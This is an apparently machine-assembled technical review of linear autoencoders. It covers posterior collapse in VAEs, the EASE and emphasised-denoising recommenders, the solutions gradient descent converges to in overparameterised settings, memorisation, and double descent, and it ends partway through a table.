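(1/2v)(b² − 2λ_i ab + βvλ_i a²)

This can be negative only if λ_i is above βv. The threshold requires both the last term, which is the penalty on the mean, and b², which comes from the noise in the code. Without b², the network could shrink a and enlarge b, and the unit would always be worth using. The penalty on the mean therefore causes collapse only together with the noise.

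They also conclude that learning the code noise does not affect collapse, since the threshold is βv whether the noise is learned or fixed. Dang and colleagues dispute this by distinguishing a lost direction from an unused unit. If the box has v = 5 and β = 1, only direction 1 survives. When both noise variances are fixed at 1, the two units can share direction 1 equally, and neither collapses. When the variances are learned, the decoder's columns must be perpendicular, so one unit encodes all of direction 1 and the other collapses. Learning the noise does not change how much information the code loses, but it concentrates the loss in particular units.

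Researchers also disagree about whether learning v prevents collapse. Wang and Ziyin show that learning v doesn't always prevent it, and that a small fixed v can. If v is learned, β and v no longer act only through their product, because the term (d/2) ln(2πv) does not scale with β. For the box, their formulas give two active units when β is below 1.33, one when β is between 1.33 and 1.93, and none above 1.93.

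At β = 1, however, their example of total collapse uses data with the same variance in every direction. Such data have no principal subspace, and noise alone accounts for all the variance. When β = 1 and the eigenvalues are unequal, as they ordinarily are, learning v works as Lucas and colleagues describe.

Recent work still attributes collapse to the prior term. Demisse (2026), in *λ-VAE*, argues that collapse starts when the reconstruction gradient on the code noise vanishes faster than the pull towards the prior. The proposed fix reduces the noise that the decoder receives but calculates the prior term as if the noise were unchanged. On binarised MNIST, this cut the number of collapsed units from 16 to 1 and improved reconstruction. The result shows that weakening the pressure to collapse keeps more units active, which the linear theory also predicts. It can't show that the pressure comes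 from the bound, because the exact likelihood of a linear model penalises weak directions in the same way.

### Training, and weighting the prior gradually

These results describe the optimum, but not how training reaches it. Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023), in *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE*, derived equations for stochastic gradient descent in the limit of many input dimensions, with a new example at every step. They fix v at 1. Their data have one hidden factor, which adds variance ρ along a single direction, plus noise of variance η in every direction. The largest eigenvalue is therefore ρ + η and the others are η.

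When β is above ρ + η, the collapsed state is stable and the model stays there however long it trains, which agrees with Wang and Ziyin's condition. Below this threshold, larger values of β produce longer plateaus before the model learns the factor. Simulations with 500 input dimensions and ρ = η = 1 closely followed the equations.

If the network has two units but the data have only one factor, the spare unit fits background noise whenever β is below η. Some collapse is therefore desirable, because it removes such units. Setting β = η gives the most accurate generative model, because subtracting η from the largest eigenvalue leaves exactly the factor's variance, ρ. But training is then very slow, because the spare unit is at its threshold.

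The equations also show that the two units' encoder weights overlap early in training and become perpendicular only gradually, although the overlap is zero in the final state for every β.

A common remedy for collapse is KL annealing, which starts with β near 0 and gradually raises it to 1. Ichikawa and Hukushima studied the schedule β = tanh(γt) for a network with one unit. The network ends in the same state as it does when trained with β = 1 throughout, so annealing can't prevent the collapse of a direction whose variance is below v. A well-chosen rate γ speeds up convergence, but a very slow schedule delays it. With ρ = η = 1 and a learning rate of 1, the delay occurs when γ is below about 0.19.

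### Collapse in deep networks

Lucas and colleagues tested whether v has the same influence in deep nonlinear VAEs. They trained fully connected networks with 200 latent variables on MNIST and convolutional networks with 500 on CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces. They counted a latent variable as collapsed if its KL divergence from the prior was below 0.01 for at least 99% of the inputs. The percentages of collapsed variables, averaged over five runs, were:

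| Initial v | MNIST, v fixed | MNIST, v learned | CelebA, v fixed | CelebA, v learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.9 | 73.8 | 80.6 | 53.3 |
| 1 | 27.4 | 47.9 | 2.5 | 54.8 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 29.3 | 32.7 | 28.8 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 23.0 | 0 | 5.6 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 27.0 | 0 | 0 |

With v fixed, the MNIST results mostly follow the linear model's prediction that less noise means less collapse. The CelebA results are less regular, with collapse rising from 2.5% at v = 1 to 74.5% at v = 0.3 before falling again.

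The linear theory fails more clearly when v is learned. It predicts that the starting value of v should not matter, but on MNIST the proportion of collapsed variables ranged from 23% to 74% across the five starting values in the table, even though v always ended between 1.18 and 1.32. Lucas and colleagues suggest that deep VAEs have local optima that the linear model lacks.

A model with fewer collapsed variables could still have a worse ELBO. On MNIST, fixing v at 0.001 left no variable collapsed but gave an ELBO of about −504,000. Re-tuning v for the trained network raised it to −1,745, still below the best run's −1,005. That run learned v from a starting value of 3, and 58% of its variables collapsed.

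KL annealing also behaved much as the linear model predicts. With v fixed, raising β from 0 to 1 over the first 100 epochs reduced collapse at first, but the variables collapsed again as β rose. On CelebA, annealing while learning v led to a smaller v and less collapse in the final model. The low β early in training lets the network learn features before the noise estimate settles, and those features then lead to a lower estimate.

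Two later groups looked for the threshold in nonlinear VAEs. Li, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) that total collapse becomes stable once v exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data covariance, whatever the architecture. On eight-dimensional Gaussian data with a largest eigenvalue of 1, a network with two hidden layers each in the encoder and decoder collapsed at v = 1, as predicted. Wang and Ziyin found that nonlinear networks trained on MNIST with v = 1 collapsed completely at a β of about 5, close to the largest eigenvalue of 5.1.

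Partial collapse is harder to predict, because a nonlinear code can explain some of the variation along directions it has not captured linearly. Li (2026), in *Residual spectral instabilities in representation learning*, replaces the missing eigenvalues with a measure of how strongly the remaining error depends on the input once the active latent variables are known. In the linear case, this measure equals the largest uncaptured eigenvalue. In a nonlinear network with four latent variables, the variables collapsed one at a time as v increased, each close to the point where v equalled the new measure. The analysis covers only small changes around a collapsed state, so it does not rule out a better solution further away.

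## What do the weights learn without a bottleneck?

A linear autoencoder with at least as many hidden units as inputs (k ≥ d) has no bottleneck, so its end-to-end map W can be any d × d matrix. If the covariance matrix Σ is invertible, the loss is zero only when W is the identity. (With fewer examples than dimensions, other maps also reach zero.) With k = 3, the network reproduces every corner of the box perfectly, as it would any other input. When k = d, the decoder can be any invertible matrix, with the encoder as its inverse, so the set of optimal weights is the same for every data set with an invertible Σ.

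In recommender systems, a perfect fit can be useless. The data often form a matrix X with one row per user and one column per item, where a 1 means the user has watched, bought or played the item. The task is to rank the items a user has not tried. Those items are all zeros in the input, so the identity scores them all zero and cannot rank them.

### Forbidding self-prediction

Steck (2019), in *Embarrassingly Shallow Autoencoders for Sparse Data*, prevented this by holding the diagonal of W at zero, so that no item can help to predict itself. The model, known as EASE, minimises

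‖X − XW‖² + α‖W‖², with W_jj = 0 for every item j

Because users are now rows, W multiplies from the right and is the transpose of the earlier end-to-end map. Column j holds the weights for predicting item j. The penalty is the product penalty, but the error is summed over users instead of averaged. EASE has no hidden layer and trains W directly, so the problem is convex and can be solved exactly with Lagrange multipliers.

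Let G = XᵀX. For binary data, G_ij is the number of users who have both item i and item j. Add a term 2γ_jW_jj to the objective for each constraint and set the gradient to zero:

(G + αI)W = G − diag(γ)

Now let P = (G + αI)⁻¹, so that G = P⁻¹ − αI. Multiplying by P gives

W = I − P diag(α + γ)

The diagonal entries of W must be zero, so 1 = P_jj(α + γ_j), which determines the multipliers. The other entries are

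W_ij = −P_ij/P_jj

For example, suppose two items have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, and let a = α/n. Then G + αI is n times the matrix with rows (1 + a, ρ) and (ρ, 1 + a), and its inverse is proportional to the matrix with rows (1 + a, −ρ) and (−ρ, 1 + a). Both weights are therefore ρ/(1 + a). Without a penalty, each weight is ρ, the ordinary regression slope, and the remaining error is 1 − ρ² per item.

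### Regression weights, not principal directions

Column j contains the coefficients of a penalised regression of item j on all the other items. For centred data without a penalty, P is the inverse of the covariance matrix, apart from a factor of n that cancels in the formula.

These weights depend on the choice of coordinates in a way that PCA does not. In the box, the three coordinates are uncorrelated, so all the weights are zero. If we turn the box by 45° in the plane of the first two coordinates, these coordinates each have variance 6.5 and their covariance is 2.5. The principal directions turn with the box, but the weights between the two coordinates change from 0 to 2.5/6.5, or about 0.38. This dependence on coordinates is reasonable for a recommender system, because each coordinate is a particular film or song.

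The principal directions can't be read off W afterwards either. Suppose two items have variances 4 and 1 and covariance 1. The weight for predicting the second from the first is 1/4, and the weight for predicting the first from the second is 1. The singular vectors of W are the coordinate axes and its eigenvectors are proportional to (1, 2) and (1, −2), while the first principal direction is about (0.96, 0.29). Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Regularization Landscape for the Linear Recommendation Models* that many penalised linear recommenders keep the singular vectors of the data and only shrink the singular values, but that this no longer holds when the diagonal is constrained to zero.

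A regression weight also differs from a correlation. Suppose items A, B and C each have variance 1, with correlations of 0.5 between A and B, 0.5 between B and C, and 0.25 between A and C. A predicts C only through B, so in the regression for C the weight on B is 0.5 and the weight on A is zero. In Gaussian data, a zero in the inverse covariance matrix means that two variables are independent given all the others. Steck therefore argues that older neighbourhood methods, which use co-occurrence counts as similarities, use the wrong matrix.

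Recommendation data are binary and usually not centred, so the Gaussian interpretation is only a guide. The regression interpretation still holds, and Steck found that centring or standardising the columns changed accuracy by no more than about a standard error. About 60% of the learned weights were negative. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy to roughly that of SLIM, an earlier model that introduced the zero diagonal but allowed only non-negative weights. The negative weights therefore provide useful evidence that a user will not like an item.

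### Why dropout still copies

*Autoencoders that don't overfit towards the Identity* (Steck, 2020) shows that dropout on the inputs only partly removes the need for the constraint. Dropout sets each input entry to zero with probability p, and the network is trained to return the original input, so it has to predict a missing item from the others.

After dropout, an input entry x_i has mean (1 − p)x_i and variance p(1 − p)x_i². If W is the trained matrix multiplied by 1 − p, the usual correction when dropout is switched off, the average loss is

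‖X − XW‖² + Σ Λ_ii W_ij², where Λ_ii = pG_ii/(1 − p)

The sum runs over all i and j. Dropout therefore only adds a penalty, which is stronger for items that more users have. (Gaussian noise of equal variance would penalise all items equally.) If Λ is the diagonal matrix of these strengths and P now stands for (G + Λ)⁻¹, the minimum is

W = I − PΛ

The diagonal of the learned weight matrix is generally not zero, because each item stays in the input with probability 1 − p, and when it does, copying it is the best prediction. For two standardised items with correlation ρ = 0.5 and p = 0.5, each item has a weight of 0.47 on itself and 0.13 on the other.

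Steck's solution was emphasised denoising, which Vincent and colleagues had introduced in 2010. It multiplies the errors on dropped entries by a and the errors on retained entries by b. With b = 0, an item's error counts only when the item is dropped from the input, so copying never helps. The off-diagonal weights are then −P_ij/P_jj, as in EASE but with the dropout penalty. In the two-item example, the weight from each item to the other is 0.25.

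Steck sets the diagonal to zero, arguing incorrectly that the optimal diagonal vanishes as b approaches zero. With a single item, copying is optimal for every positive b, however small. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Linear Autoencoder Recommenders with Decoupled Expected Quadratic Loss*, prove that the solution is unique when b is positive, but that any diagonal is optimal when b is zero. The choice of diagonal doesn't affect recommendations if the ranking leaves out items the user already has, because a diagonal weight only multiplies an item's own input.

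Copying also shrinks the off-diagonal weights. With plain dropout they are −P_ijΛ_jj, which equal the zero-diagonal weights multiplied by 1 − W_jj. In the example, this factor is 0.53, which reduces the weight from 0.25 to 0.13. Without a bottleneck, copying therefore only scales down the scores of each unseen item, but it can change the ranking because it scales down some items more than others, especially those that the rest predict poorly.

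With a bottleneck, the entries of W can't vary independently, so copying also uses capacity. On Netflix data covering 17,769 films, copying began to reduce accuracy once the width exceeded about 100. Steck compared several objectives at a width of 1,000 on three standard data sets: MovieLens-20M (film ratings), Netflix and the Million Song Dataset (MSD). The scores are nDCG@100, which measures the quality of the first 100 recommendations, counts correct ones near the top more heavily and has a maximum of 1.

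| Training objective, width 1,000 | MovieLens-20M | Netflix | MSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum penalty | 0.376 | 0.357 | 0.249 |
| Product penalty | 0.407 | 0.369 | 0.266 |
| Product penalty, strength set per item | 0.417 | 0.384 | 0.314 |
| Emphasised denoising | 0.420 | 0.394 | 0.320 |

The sum penalty, which makes the principal directions recoverable from the decoder, gives the worst recommendations. One likely reason is that it removes weak directions, while the product penalty only shrinks them.

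Emphasised denoising makes distance in the code a poor measure of similarity. It keeps each item from predicting itself, which requires the item's encoder weights to be nearly perpendicular to its decoder weights. If two similar items had similar encoder weights, neither could predict the other, so training pushes those weights apart. For many groups of similar films in the Netflix data, the encoder weights were close to perpendicular to one another.

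### Rankings against deep autoencoders

The main comparison uses the 2018 experimental set-up of Liang and colleagues, who also developed Mult-VAE, a nonlinear variational autoencoder for recommendation. The test users are not in the training data. Each model receives part of a test user's history and ranks the remaining items. The table gives nDCG@100, with standard errors of 0.001 to 0.002. The emphasised model has no bottleneck, and its scores come from Li and colleagues.

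| Model | MovieLens-20M | Netflix | MSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | 0.191 | 0.159 | 0.058 |
| SLIM (linear) | 0.401 | 0.379 | did not finish |
| Mult-DAE (deep denoising) | 0.419 | 0.380 | 0.313 |
| Mult-VAE (deep variational) | 0.426 | 0.386 | 0.316 |
| EASE (linear) | 0.420 | 0.393 | 0.389 |
| Emphasised denoising (linear) | 0.424 | 0.398 | 0.392 |

Mult-VAE scores slightly higher than EASE on MovieLens-20M, but EASE scores higher on Netflix and 23% higher on MSD. Training EASE took under two minutes on Netflix and under 20 on MSD for each penalty strength tried. The slowest step is inverting a d × d matrix, whose size doesn't depend on the number of users.

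Steck attributes the large gap on MSD to the need for personal recommendations, since recommending popular songs works very badly there. EASE also recommended less popular songs more often than Mult-VAE did. The width-1,000 results suggest that the gap comes from the missing bottleneck. At that width, the emphasised linear model scores 0.320 on MSD, about the same as Mult-VAE, and without a bottleneck it scores 0.392. On the other two data sets, removing the bottleneck adds only 0.004.

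*From Knots to Knobs* (2026) reports a similar pattern for ELSA, another linear autoencoder with a zero diagonal. On MSD, ELSA's nDCG@20 rose from 0.239 at a width of 512 to 0.293 at 2,048. The best Mult-VAE reached 0.242 at a width of 1,024, the largest tested for that model.

In later results, the zero diagonal matters less for accuracy than Steck claimed in calling it the most crucial property. Li and colleagues kept the dropout penalty but removed the zero-diagonal constraint, and got scores of 0.424, 0.395 and 0.387, at most 0.005 lower than with emphasised denoising. A small effect is plausible because, without a bottleneck, the constraint only rescales the scores of unseen items.

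### Where these models stand in 2026

Guo and colleagues extended emphasised denoising to positive b and found an algorithm that needs about as much computation as EASE. With an added uniform penalty, the model improved slightly on earlier linear models. On MSD, for example, the share of relevant items found in the top 20 (recall@20) rose from 0.3336 to 0.3344. On Yelp2018, a data set of visits to local businesses, the best b was larger than a, so training put more weight on copying. Guo and colleagues suggest that when items outnumber users, there are too few observations per item to estimate the relations between items reliably.

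They also compared linear models with more recent deep ones. On Amazon-Books, their linear model had a recall@20 of 0.0751, 27% higher than the best deep model's 0.0590. A linear model trained with the older dropout penalty and without a zero diagonal did equally well, so the lead doesn't depend on the new objective. The best deep models scored higher on Yelp2018 (0.0737 to 0.0685) and on Gowalla, a data set of location check-ins (0.1872 to 0.1845).

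Mallea, Nebot and Mugica (2026), in *Alternatives to Shallow Autoencoders for Collaborative Filtering*, tested EASE against other methods and against a user-side version, which predicts each user's row from the rows of other users. The nDCG@100 scores were:

| Model | Gowalla | Yelp2018 | MovieLens-1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mult-VAE | 0.181 | 0.094 | 0.393 |
| LightGCN (graph network) | 0.210 | 0.093 | 0.400 |
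| EASE | 0.201 | 0.094 | 0.410 |
| User-side EASE | 0.183 | 0.096 | 0.434 |
| SVD-AE | 0.212 | 0.102 | 0.426 |

EASE matches or beats Mult-VAE on all three data sets but loses to SVD-AE, another linear autoencoder, whose closed-form solution is based on a truncated SVD. The user-side version helps most on MovieLens-1M, the only data set of the three with more users than items.

EASE has no information about an item that nobody has tried, because all the item's co-occurrence counts are zero. *LLM-Enhanced Linear Autoencoders for Recommendation* (2025) adds item descriptions processed by a language model. On three data sets, EASE trained only on these descriptions scored 24% to 66% lower than EASE trained on user histories, depending on the data set, accuracy measure and language model.

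### A bound on the error for new users

Ranking scores from a few data sets do not guarantee how well a model will perform for other users. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Multivariate Linear Regression and Linear Autoencoders* (Guo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper bound on the expected squared error that holds with a chosen probability. The bound applies to weights drawn at random from a distribution, not to one fixed matrix. It is the sum of the average error on a sample of users, a penalty for how far the distribution is from one chosen before seeing that sample, and a term for how much the error can vary.

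For deep networks, such bounds are often too loose to be informative. For EASE, the choice of Gaussian distributions gives a closed-form optimum, so the bound is practical to compute even with hundreds of millions of weights. With 99% probability and a penalty of α = 1,000, the results were:

| | MovieLens-20M | Netflix | MSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected error | 59.2 | 85.0 | 15.6 |
| Upper bound | 120.2 | 171.4 | 31.5 |

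The bound was about twice the expected error at all seven penalty strengths tested. Models with lower bounds usually ranked items better, but the penalty that gave the lowest bound did not always give the best ranking. The two can differ partly because the squared error also penalises high scores for items already in the input, which a recommender normally leaves out.

The bound is not yet a practical guarantee for a new service. Computing it requires the co-occurrence matrix for the whole population of users, and anyone who has that matrix can calculate the expected error of a given W directly. The researchers used the full data set as the population. They also replaced one term with a simpler upper limit that does not depend on the number of users in the sample, so the bound may not approach the true error as the sample grows.

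## What happens when parameters outnumber the data?

With fewer examples than dimensions and no bottleneck, infinitely many linear maps have zero training loss. The one a linear autoencoder learns depends on the training method and the starting weights.

### The solution that gradient descent picks

Take a single-layer linear autoencoder, which has no hidden layer and trains the d × d matrix W directly. Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders*, solve this case exactly. With the loss halved as before, a step of gradient descent with step size η is

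W ← W + η(I − W)Σ

Each step multiplies I − W, the part that W still lacks, by I − ηΣ. Starting from W = 0, after t steps

W = I − (I − ηΣ)^t

This matrix has the same eigenvectors as Σ, and its eigenvalue along principal direction i is 1 − (1 − ηλ_i)^t. If η is below 1/λ₁, this eigenvalue rises toward 1 as t grows when λ_i is positive, and stays at exactly 0 when λ_i is zero. The directions with positive variance span the same space as the training examples, so gradient descent converges to P, the orthogonal projection onto that space.

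P is also the minimum-norm solution. Any map that reproduces the examples leaves their whole span unchanged, so WP = P and

W = P + W(I − P)

The two terms act on perpendicular spaces, so their squared sizes add to give ‖W‖² = ‖P‖² + ‖W(I − P)‖². The total is smallest when the last term is zero, which means W = P.

The earlier training set with only two corners of the box, (3, 2, 1) and (3, −2, 1), has variance 10 along (3, 0, 1), variance 4 along the second coordinate and none along (1, 0, −3). Many maps have zero training loss on this set, and gradient descent starting from zero converges to the one that maps (1, 0, −3) to zero. This map reconstructs the unseen corner (3, 2, −1) as (2.4, 2, 0.8), which gives the squared error of 3.6 found earlier. Stopping early would shrink the output along the two learned directions, but the output would still lie in the span of the training data.

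### What training leaves untouched

Now start from some other matrix W₀. The update is a multiple of (I − W)Σ, and Σ(I − P) = 0, so W(I − P) never changes. Training converges to

W = P + W₀(I − P)

The map is correct on the training span, and outside it the starting weights remain as they were. If W₀ is the identity, the network reconstructs every input perfectly, but it has learned nothing. If the entries of W₀ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ², the expected squared error on a new input x is

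(1 + dσ²)‖(I − P)x‖²

With σ² = 1/d, a common starting scale, the random weights double the error. For the unseen corner it rises from 3.6 to 7.2.

*Identity Crisis* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2019) proves the same formula for a single training example and illustrates it with a one-layer network trained on one image of a handwritten 7. When given a blend of that 7 and another digit, the network returned a blend of the 7 and white noise. Its outputs for other images looked random.

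A hidden layer changes what happens outside the span. With two matrices, training can't start from zero, because zero is a saddle point. Training still leaves the encoder's response to directions outside the span, W1(I − P), unchanged, but it changes the decoder. On those directions, the end-to-end map is the trained decoder applied to the encoder's starting weights, so it shrinks to zero as the starting weights shrink. With one training example and small starting weights, the decoder's columns all end up almost exactly along that example, so the network's response to an unfamiliar input is a faint copy of the example instead of noise.

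This may partly explain another result of Zhang and colleagues. In their experiments, two-layer networks still produced noise, but deeper linear networks tended strongly to return the training image whatever the input, as deep nonlinear networks did. (Without biases, the closest a linear network can come to this is returning different multiples of the image.) The extra layers are redundant parameters, but when the data don't determine a single best map, they affect which one training finds.

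A dataset can have more examples than dimensions and still fail to span the space. Zhang and colleagues also trained a one-layer network on 60,000 MNIST digits of 784 pixels each. It reproduced new digits well but failed on images that did not resemble digits. Some pixels near the edge are black in every training digit, so Σ is not invertible. Many other directions have so little variance that gradient descent hardly learns them.

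### How much of a new input survives

If the data are isotropic, meaning that they have the same variance in every direction, n examples span a random n-dimensional subspace with no preferred orientation. The average of P over many training sets must then be a multiple of the identity. The diagonal entries of P always sum to n, so the multiple is n/d. On average, the map keeps a fraction n/d of a new input's squared length and loses

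1 − n/d

With 1,000 dimensions and 100 examples, it loses 90%. With 500 examples it loses half, and with 1,000 it loses nothing. The loss is usually smaller on real data because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions. If all the data lie in a 20-dimensional subspace, 20 independent examples are enough, however large d is.

The error falls steadily to zero at n = d, which is where ordinary regression often does worst. Suppose we predict targets Y from inputs X. The minimum-norm solution is YX⁺, where the pseudoinverse X⁺ contains the reciprocals of the singular values of X. When n is close to d, the smallest singular value is usually close to zero, so its reciprocal is huge and any noise in Y is greatly amplified. In an autoencoder the target is the input itself, so the map is XX⁺. The singular values cancel their reciprocals, leaving the projection P, which never amplifies anything.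 (A denoising autoencoder has a target that differs from its input, so the cancellation fails and its error can peak.)

Adding a training example never shrinks the span of the training data, so the error of the minimum-norm map without a bottleneck never rises on any fixed input, whether or not the data are isotropic.

### Is this memorisation?

Radhakrishnan and colleagues use "memorisation" for a tendency of training to produce functions that concentrate around the training examples. They count projection onto the span of those examples as the linear case, and they justify the term by saying that one can recover training examples from the network.

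But the linear map returns mixtures of examples. The reconstruction (2.4, 2, 0.8) is 0.9 times the first training corner minus 0.1 times the second. We also can't recover the training set from P. Training on (3, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) would give exactly the same map as training on the two corners, because both pairs span the same plane. Even with a single example, we can recover only the line the example lies on, not its length or sign.

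Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2020), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, distinguish interpolation, which means fitting the training data exactly, from memorisation, which also requires that one can recover the data from the network. By that standard, a linear autoencoder trained on two or more examples interpolates but does not memorise. Zhang and colleagues use "memorisation" more narrowly, for a network that gives the same output for every input, and they note that their one-layer network learned neither that constant function nor the identity.

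The projection does reveal some information about its training data, because anyone with a candidate image can check whether the map returns it unchanged. When n is far below d, an unrelated image would almost never pass this test, but any mixture of training images would.

Nonlinear networks can memorise in the stricter sense. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a seven-layer nonlinear autoencoder on 100 MNIST images, then fed it new images and passed each output back in as the next input. The sequences converged almost exclusively to individual training images. A convolutional autoencoder trained on ten CIFAR-10 images, one from each class, turned arbitrary inputs into one of those ten images in a single pass. In the 2020 paper, a network stored 500 photographs this way. The researchers started sequences from 40,000 test images and 20,000 images of random noise, and found none that converged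 to anything other than a training image.

These networks store examples as attractors, points to which all nearby inputs converge when the map is applied repeatedly. A linear autoencoder can't do this, because if Wx = x, then W(1.01x) = 1.01x, so a slightly enlarged copy of the example also stays where it is. If the map is a projection P, applying it again after the first pass changes nothing, because P² = P.

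Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler calculate the effect of the nonlinearity for one hidden layer, one training example of length 1 and specially chosen starting weights. Let φ be the function applied at each hidden unit and v the input that each unit receives from the example after training. Near the example, the largest factor by which the map multiplies a small deviation is

φ′(v)v/φ(v)

If φ is linear, each pass multiplies deviations along the example by exactly 1, so they persist. With a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that levels off at both ends, the factor is about 0.26 in the paper's worked case, so each pass removes roughly three quarters of the deviation.

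A network can memorise training examples in this way and still perform well on new data. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network on 50,000 MNIST digits until its mean squared error was 0.0012 on the training set and 0.0016 on test digits. One pass through the network reproduced a test digit almost perfectly, but repeatedly feeding the output back in turned some test digits into training examples.

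Some nonlinear networks behave more like the linear one. In *Benefits of Jointly Training Autoencoders*, Nguyen, Wong and Hegde (2020) analyse two-layer networks in the limit of infinite width, with hidden units that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. The trained network's output is a combination of training examples, weighted by their similarity to the input, plus a term left over from the starting weights. This has the same structure as P + W₀(I − P), except that the weights on the examples are not linear in the input.

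### Depth in linear convolutional networks

A convolutional layer computes each output pixel from a small neighbourhood of input pixels and uses the same weights everywhere in the image, so each patch of the image acts as a training example. A 3 × 3 filter has nine weights, and a 28 × 28 image gives it 784 patches to fit. If those patches span all nine dimensions, the only filter that reproduces the image is the one that copies the central pixel, so the layer learns the identity from one image. Zhang and colleagues found that nonlinear convolutional networks with up to five layers also learned a good approximation to the identity from one image of a digit, while a 20-layer network returned that image for every input.

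Radhakrishnan and colleagues show why a linear convolutional network needs depth to learn the projection instead. The projection onto a single image x is xxᵀ/‖x‖², so each nonzero pixel in x influences every other nonzero pixel, even one in the opposite corner. A layer with 3 × 3 filters spreads information by only one pixel in each direction. The network therefore needs at least s − 1 layers for s × s images, or 27 for MNIST digits. Adding filters to each layer does not help, because it does not spread information any farther.

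This many layers may still not be enough. For two random 3 × 3 images, the minimum is two layers. The projection onto their span would have two eigenvalues of 1 and the rest at zero, so the third eigenvalue measures how far a trained network is from it:

| Layers | Third eigenvalue, 1 filter per layer | Third eigenvalue, 128 filters per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
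| 8 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

The researchers suggest s⁴/9 layers as a rule of thumb for s × s images, because a network with one filter per layer then has as many weights as a full matrix. This gives 9 layers for 3 × 3 images and 267 for 7 × 7. Networks of that depth did learn the projection when trained on one image, starting from weights close to zero, with all other eigenvalues at about 0.02 or less.

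For the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10, the rule would require more than 116,000 layers. Shrinking the image inside the network lowers this number. A linear network that first reduced a CIFAR-10 photograph to 4 × 4 needed only 29 layers. Another network, which reduced its input to a single position, was trained on two photographs. When it was then given random noise, it returned linear combinations of the two, as a fully connected linear autoencoder would.

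### Redundant parameters when data are plentiful

When the training examples span all d dimensions, widening a linear autoencoder never raises its test error, provided the network reaches the minimum of the training loss. *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (Rahimi, Refael and colleagues, 2024) proves this for networks of any depth, trained on data that may contain noise and tested on clean data. Widening the bottleneck lowers the test error or leaves it unchanged, and widening any other layer has no effect on it.

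The proof needs little beyond Baldi and Hornik's theorem. Since the optimal map keeps the first k principal directions of the training data, whatever the widths of the other layers, the squared error on a test input x is

‖x‖² − (u₁ᵀx)² − … − (u_kᵀx)²

The subspace for width k lies inside the subspace for width k + 1, so adding a unit subtracts one more square, which can't be negative. This holds for every test input, even if training noise has made all the directions u_i wrong.

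For example, suppose the clean data are the four points (±3, ±2, 0), but the training inputs also contain noise of variance 20 in the third coordinate. The noisy coordinate becomes the first principal direction, so a network with one hidden unit spends it on noise:

| Bottleneck width | Clean test error, trained on clean data | Clean test error, trained on noisy data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 13 |
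| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

Training on noisy data raises the error at widths 1 and 2, but the error still never increases with width. At full width the network has zero test error because it has learned the identity, and the test inputs are already the desired outputs. If the test inputs were also noisy and the network had to return the clean points, the identity would leave all the noise in. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler object more broadly to this measure of generalisation, since the identity achieves zero test error without any training.

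The theorem assumes that the training data have full rank, meaning that they span all d dimensions. It therefore covers redundant parameters but not datasets with fewer examples than dimensions. Rahimi and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because full rank is almost certain when there are enough samples and many of them are noisy. Their synthetic experiments used 5,000 examples with 50 features each.

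When there are too few examples to span the input space, the encoder's response to directions outside their span doesn't affect the training loss. If training finds the minimum-norm solution, the learned subspaces are still nested, and the error stops falling once the bottleneck width k reaches the number of examples n. If the encoder instead starts from small random weights with variance σ², each hidden unit up to the n-th adds about σ²‖(I − P)x‖² to the expected error, where P projects onto the training span. Widening the bottleneck can then raise the test error if the new direction removes less error than the extra unit adds.

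### The dispute over double descent

In supervised learning, the peak of double descent typically comes when a model is just large enough to fit its training data exactly. Researchers disagree about whether autoencoders trained on plain reconstruction have such a peak.

Lupidi, Gideoni and Jayalath (2023) proposed in *Does Double Descent Occur in Self-Supervised Learning?* that double descent does not occur when a model learns from unlabelled data. They generated 50-dimensional data from 20 latent variables plus noise and trained nonlinear autoencoders of many sizes. Test error only fell as the hidden layers widened, and it followed a single U-shaped curve as the code widened. Many of the networks fitted the training data closely, so they were large enough for a peak in test error to appear.

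Lupidi and colleagues also trained a linear autoencoder with 25 inputs and a bottleneck of 20, using between 8 and 1.1 million examples, and again found no peak. The network had 29,445 parameters, so the usual rule of comparing parameters with examples times outputs would put the peak near 1,200 examples. But the parameter count means little for a linear network, because this one's end-to-end map has only 600 degrees of freedom. The network can fit the data exactly only if they span no more than about 20 dimensions. The range of examples was wide enough to cover both the 1,200-example mark and the point where an exact fit stops being possible.

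Part of the case against double descent rests on a result about a different task. Lupidi and colleagues and Rahimi and colleagues both cite work by Gedon, Ribeiro and Schön as showing that PCA has no double descent. But in *No double descent in PCA*, Gedon (2023) studies the error from predicting a label by regression on the PCA coordinates. The title of the later version, *No Double Descent in Principal Component Regression* (Gedon, Ribeiro and Schön, 2024), makes this clear.

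The mechanism also differs. In direct regression, label noise adds an error that grows with the reciprocals of the covariance eigenvalues, and the smallest eigenvalues approach zero when n is close to d. PCA discards the directions with the smallest eigenvalues, so Gedon and colleagues describe it as a regulariser that prevents the peak. If PCA keeps every direction, the method is direct regression again and the peak returns. Rahimi and colleagues contrast the PCA result with other studies that found double descent in regression on principal components, but all of these results concern supervised prediction. Plain reconstruction has no separate label noise to amplify, so the peak is absent whether or not any directions are discarded.

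Unlike Lupidi and colleagues, Rahimi and colleagues found peaks for nonlinear autoencoders. They reused almost the same synthetic set-up but made the noise much stronger, added it to only some of the training examples, and tested on clean data. The noise level is expressed as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB). At 20 dB, the signal's average squared length is 100 times the noise's, and at −15 dB the noise's is about 32 times the signal's.

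| Experiment | Network | Signal-to-noise ratio | Noisy training examples | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lupidi and colleagues, synthetic | nonlinear | 20 dB | 100% | no |
| Rahimi and colleagues, synthetic | nonlinear | 0 dB | 80% | no |
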